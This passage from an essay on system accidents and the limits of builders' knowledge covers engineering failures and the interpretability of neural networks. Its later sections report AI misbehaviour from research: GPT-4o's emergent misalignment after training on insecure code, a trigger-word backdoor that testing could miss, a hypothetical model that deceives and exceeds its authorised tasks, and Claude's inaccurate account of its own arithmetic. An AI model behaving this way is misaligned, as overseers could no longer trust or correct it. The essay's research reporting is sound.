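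Each of these problems was minor or familiar, and their combination caused the damage. A system can also fail when none of its parts does. Investigators think NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding, and the software took this for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as their makers intended.

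Perrow thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix problems. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were inherent, not because they were frequent.

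Counting supports him, since a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody tests them all. Communications of the ACM's *Risks Relating to System Compositions* makes a similar point about software. Engineers would like to prove a whole system safe from what they know about its components, but they can do so only if the relevant properties survive when the components are put together. For example, security rules that are sensible on their own may contradict one another.

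Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow had seen a conflict between tight coupling, which requires strict central control because there is no time to discuss what to do, and complex interactions, which require people on the spot to use their own judgement. The Berkeley group found that carriers combine central control with local judgement. The crew follows rank in routine work, but when many aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes.

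These observations show only that organisations can make accidents much rarer, and La Porte did not claim that they could abolish them. The group had also chosen organisations with good records. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. He found many close calls, some caused partly by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. A safety measure also caused an accident at the Fermi nuclear plant near Detroit in 1966, when a piece of metal that engineers had added to the reactor came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

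Andrew Hopkins questioned Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was at low power, so little harm resulted. Engineers who investigated wanted the manufacturer to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Hopkins is right that this interaction was foreseeable by 1979. Perrow's theory does better with interactions that are new, which nobody can learn about from an earlier incident.

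### Why most things work as expected

Most lifts, bridges and kettles do what their builders expect, though the builders rarely work this out from a complete description of the parts. They use building methods that require less knowledge than that.

An engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes may design it to carry 20. The beam will then hold even if she is wrong about the load or the steel by almost a factor of two. The margin protects her from limited errors in a quantity she has considered. Ritonavir's capsules had almost no margin. If they had contained less than half the drug that Form I allowed, Form II would probably have stayed dissolved at room temperature, although patients would have had to swallow more capsules. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a generous margin for the steady push of the wind, but it fell in 1940 in a wind much weaker than its designers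 had allowed for, because the moving air made the deck twist further and further.

*Modular design* reduces the number of interactions that builders have to understand. If engineers divide 100 parts into ten modules of ten, and only whole modules affect one another, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, which makes 495 pairs to consider instead of 4,950. But designers have to enforce the separation. In one common standard for digital chips, a chip that sends a 0 must keep its output below 0.4 volts, and the chip that receives it must read anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A stray disturbance of 0.3 volts therefore does nothing, and the next chip sends out a clean 0. Designers also use a clock to make each stage wait until its inputs have settled. Thompson left out the clock and rewarded any string that worked, so nothing kept his cells from using the stray influences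 that these rules suppress. Modularity fails whenever parts affect one another in ways the designers did not know about.

Builders who use *standard parts* benefit from other people's experience. Nobody has to work out the strength of an ordinary bolt from its atoms, because manufacturers have tested many like it and millions are in use. This experience carries over only if the new conditions resemble the old ones in every way that matters. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software grew past 32,767, the largest value that fit in the space provided. The backup navigation computer shut down, followed by the main one, which ran the same software, and the rocket broke apart less than a minute after launch.

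*Testing* lets builders learn what a thing does without deriving it. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. By this rule, Abbott's 240 good batches implied a failure rate of at most 1.25%. At that rate, the chance that the next ten batches would all fail was about 1 in 10¹⁹. The arithmetic was right, but the rule holds only if later batches are made under the same conditions as earlier ones, and the arrival of Form II changed those conditions.

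Some builders keep testing after release because they cannot follow in detail what their system does. The software engineer nelhage, who worked on systems at the payment company Stripe, spent a lot of time investigating why individual machines had crashed, and never solved many of the cases. He came to think it was usually better to keep the service running when a machine crashes, for example by sending the failed request to another machine. Engineers also release changes gradually and watch the error rate. These methods depend on failures showing up quickly and doing little damage before someone reverses the change, which is often true of a website but was not true of Ariane 5.

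Finally, builders can *stay within the range they have tested*. A pump that works at 10 °C and at 30 °C will very likely work at 20 °C, since most materials change gradually between those temperatures. Builders still have to know which conditions to keep constant, and Abbott had no reason to monitor its air for a crystal that nobody had seen. The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets knew to watch the temperature. During the coldest launch so far, at about 12 °C, rubber seals in the boosters had let hot gas past them. The evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, the engineers advised against launching at any lower temperature. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at about 2 °C. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

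## Neural networks whose every number is known

Developers of a neural network can read every number in it, copy it exactly and change any part of it. By contrast, the chemists at Abbott could not see a stray crystal in the air, and nobody could watch a shuttle's seal from the inside during a launch. Even so, developers often cannot tell what a network will do with a new input except by running it.

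### What developers write and what training sets

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. Here is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1:

```
first neuron     x + y        (or 0 if that is negative)
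second neuron    x + y - 1    (or 0 if that is negative)
output           first - 2 × second
```

The output is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If both are 1, the neurons give 2 and 1, and the output is 0. So the network detects whether exactly one input is 1, and anyone can see why from the numbers.

I chose those numbers by hand, but developers of large networks do not choose theirs. They write the *architecture* (the number of neurons and how they connect) and a *training objective*, which scores the network's outputs, and they select the data. The weights start as random numbers. After each batch of examples, a program works out which small change to each weight would have improved the score and makes it.

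Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model may have hundreds of billions of weights.

Training is therefore much less mysterious than the network it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves. It compares a trained network with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in the 1970s to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Their program checked 1,834 arrangements by a method they had written. If a trained network checked the same arrangements, we could see which one it was checking, but generally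 not how.

All three premises of the builder's inference hold for a trained network. The weights and architecture are the parts and their arrangement, the rules of arithmetic are the laws, and together with the input (and the seed, if the program picks tokens at random) they fix the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They say a network's properties supervene on these low-level facts, and that researchers still do not understand the system. Researchers lack this understanding because they do not know what the facts imply, not because any physical fact is missing.

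Builders can find some of the consequences by brute force. They learn which weights a training procedure produces by running it. There may be no easier way, since the result can be extremely sensitive to the starting point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a 2021 experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. Builders can also run a finished network to see what it does with one input, but they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

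*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* concludes that a network's abilities are not reducible to what its neurons do. This is usually true if it means that people cannot work out the abilities by inspecting neurons one at a time. But a computer that does only the neurons' arithmetic reproduces everything the network does, so the abilities are not strongly emergent.

### The dispute over the word "understand"

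Guest and colleagues object to people who call these networks mysterious. They blame the word "understanding", which has no technical meaning in such claims and which, they argue, people use to sell AI by making it seem mystical. They also point out that a single neuron does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability from several measurements. Since statisticians understand logistic regression, Guest and colleagues ask why we can't understand thousands of these units as well as one.

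kripken, a blogger with a background in computer science and neuroscience, answers that we know a network's task and its arithmetic but not the algorithm in between, the middle of Marr's three levels. Developers who train a network on chess games do not tell it whether to memorise positions or calculate moves, so they have to investigate the finished network to find out.

He also denies that many units are just more of the same, and the small network above shows why. A single neuron cannot detect whether exactly one input is on. To respond to *x* alone and to *y* alone, but not when both are off, it needs a positive weight on each input. Its total is then even higher when both are on, so it responds in that case too. Two neurons feeding an output can solve the problem, and large networks can in principle carry out any algorithm. But Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that we understand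 the small network completely by understanding its units. kripken's stronger point is about scale. Physicists who knew how one particle moves still had more to learn about gases, and they learned it from statistical mechanics.

So far the two sides agree about nearly every fact, including that nobody can predict everything a network does. kripken says they disagree because people use "understanding" differently, and he does not think the other side's usage is wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by many researchers in the field, sets a more demanding standard. It defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Knowing the architecture and the objective is not enough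 to meet that standard.

One disagreement is about what networks contain, not about words. In passages that kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues write that networks "can only but provide correlations" and, like databases, "exclusively house data". In their view, we do not understand the data compressed inside. kripken answers that there are many ways to compress data and that each is an algorithm. In an example he takes from the writer Ted Chiang, the way to compress a million sums as far as possible is to write a calculator program. He also gives a language model a passage about a character called Crevyzik, a name that surely appears nowhere in its training text, and the model summarises it correctly. The model may treat names as variables, as algebra does, but he says nobody knows the details. Researchers can take a network apart to investigate whether it contains a method worth discovering.

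### Addition on five dials

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and on this one, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

Nobody told the network how to add. The team found that it treats numbers as turns of a dial. If each step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.2°, then 50 is a turn of 159° and 80 is a turn of 255°. Together they go once round the dial and a further 54°, which is 17 steps. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using rules from school trigonometry, such as

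cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is the cosine of the angle between *c* and the true total. The right answer scores 1. On this dial, though, 18 would score 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The network avoids near ties by using five dials with much larger steps, and adding up the scores:

| Size of one step | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 18 (wrong) |
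|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 112° | 1 | −0.37 |
| 131° | 1 | −0.65 |
| 134° | 1 | −0.69 |
| 166° | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total, if all five count equally | 5 | −1.97 |

The team tested this account by intervening on the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies that correspond to the dials, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others. A formula using only the five dials accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

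This is a good answer to the claim that networks only house data, at least if housing data means storing the training examples. The network was right on nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs it had not been trained on. Guest and colleagues might still call the result a correlation between inputs and outputs. But a list of the training pairs would not contain those answers, and researchers had to discover the method the network uses to produce them.

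The network's accuracy also gave a misleading picture of its progress. It soon got all its training pairs right but failed on most others until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly succeeded on the rest, an effect called *grokking*. The dials inside the network had been gradually getting stronger for some time, and the sudden improvement came as training removed what the network had memorised.

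Other researchers then found that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the mechanisms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so whether two networks add "the same way" depends on how much detail we include in describing them.

More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explained why training produces dials in a simpler, two-layer network. It describes training as a kind of lottery. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and training amplifies one that began with an advantage by chance. This begins to explain how a training recipe leads to particular weights, which developers can otherwise learn only by running the training. The explanation is for a very simple task,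 adding numbers as on a clock face.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are far larger, and their single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many neurons, which they call *features*. In 2025 Anthropic used features to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. The researchers built an imitation of the model from features that people can usually interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

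In a neural network adding 36 and 59, researchers found two paths working side by side. One estimates the total as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method when they traced the model's computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add. So developers cannot learn what algorithm a network uses just by asking it.

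The researchers had set out to show that the model writes rhyming verse without planning ahead, but to their surprise, they found that features for a possible rhyme, "rabbit", were active before the model began the line that would end with it. When they suppressed those features, the line ended with "habit". In a note also called *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights their finding that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits.

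The checks on the original model matter because finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might read the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information. Similarly, the activity of Jonas and Kording's transistors matched a dot's brightness for no useful reason. A better test is to erase the information and see what changes. In an experiment described in Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

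Anthropic's tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. The published examples are mostly successes. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The results show that a language model contains algorithms and that people can find some of them, but they don't provide a general account of what the model will do.

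### Bad code and unrelated questions

Predicting what training will do to a model is a harder test of builders' knowledge than explaining it afterwards. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that few people would have predicted. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

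About 20% of its answers to a selected set of such questions were what the team called *misaligned*. Some said that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The team named the effect *emergent misalignment* because the training examples contained nothing like these answers.

The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The effect almost disappeared when the team used similar code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on secure code did not produce it either.

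Betley's team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without telling them which were real, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is decent evidence that experts had not expected the effect, even if it seems predictable in hindsight. However, the researchers were judging a list, not making their own forecasts.

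Within months, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation. They found a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on text associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. Perhaps training on bad code strengthens a general tendency to write like such a character, because that is one way to make the bad code more likely. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

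Millière and Buckner note that people can often trace a model's abilities back to its data once they know what to look for. For example, a model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is less mysterious given the thousands of chess games in its training text. But they say that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training it. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting what arises in training and fine-tuning as an open problem in the field.

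### What tests can find

Developers therefore learn much of what they know about a new model by testing it. For example, a company about to release a model might cancel the release after finding in tests that the model deceives people more often than the previous one did and strays outside its authorised tasks.

The company chose the architecture, the objectives and the data, and it has every weight. It still has to find the problem by testing the product under controlled conditions, as a drug company does to find out that a batch fails to dissolve. In one way this is a success for builders, because they learn about the behaviour in time to act on it, which Wiener feared they could not do.

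Tests reveal only what a model does in situations like the ones tested. Betley's team also trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the trigger was present. Testers who did not know the word could have asked thousands of questions and concluded that nothing was wrong. The trigger's effect was in the weights, but nobody yet has a dependable way to search weights for hidden behavior of this kind.

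### "It is only matrix multiplication"

Some people argue, without testing a language model, that it cannot reason because it only multiplies tables of numbers or only predicts the next token. In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner named this the *redescription fallacy*. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing.

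The descriptions may be true, but they leave out how a system's operations are organised, so it is a fallacy to infer from them what the system *cannot* do. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find two further mistakes in the version about tokens. It ignores later training, which has other objectives, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, observe that by the same logic people are "just" selected to pass on their genes.

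It is also hard to say why the redescription should stop at tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why someone who calls a model a mere token predictor doesn't go further and call it a mere number cruncher. The natural answer is that "token predictor" gives useful information that "number cruncher" leaves out. A higher-level description, such as "it is adding two numbers", may be worth keeping for the same reason.

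An argument from basic operations can still be sound if someone supplies the missing step. A single neuron only applies a simple function to a weighted sum, and a proof shows that it therefore cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Complexity theorists have proved similar limits for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For example, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in one pass. These limits may not apply when a program runs the model repeatedly and feeds its output back in, as chatbots do.

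Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a model *can* reason, either. Tables and brains are both collections of atoms, but tables don't think. kripken accepts that although networks can carry out any algorithm in principle, this doesn't establish which ones training actually finds. Finding out what a particular model can do requires testing it or tracing its mechanism.

### Whether ignorance is evidence of a mind

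Guest and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, which is to reason that because nobody understands how these networks work, and nobody understands consciousness, the networks may be conscious. kripken agrees that this conclusion doesn't follow, though he thinks the starting point is true.

Ignorance of a network's algorithm is not evidence that the network has a mind. If it were, there would have been some reason to think the network that adds modulo 113 had a mind until researchers worked out that it uses cosines and sines. Likewise, nobody takes the Antihydra Turing machine to be thinking just because we don't know whether it ever halts.

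kripken mentions one view on which the gap in our knowledge does matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If so, a network whose algorithm we don't know might turn out to have the right kind. But this makes the algorithm relevant to the question without giving any reason to expect one answer over the other, just as not knowing what is in a locked drawer gives no reason to think it contains a passport.

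Klatzmann and Doerig report that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less on why. They think researchers should find out which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness by comparing cases where people are conscious of something with cases where they are not. Researchers could then look for the same processing in a network, but they would need to know the algorithm the network runs.
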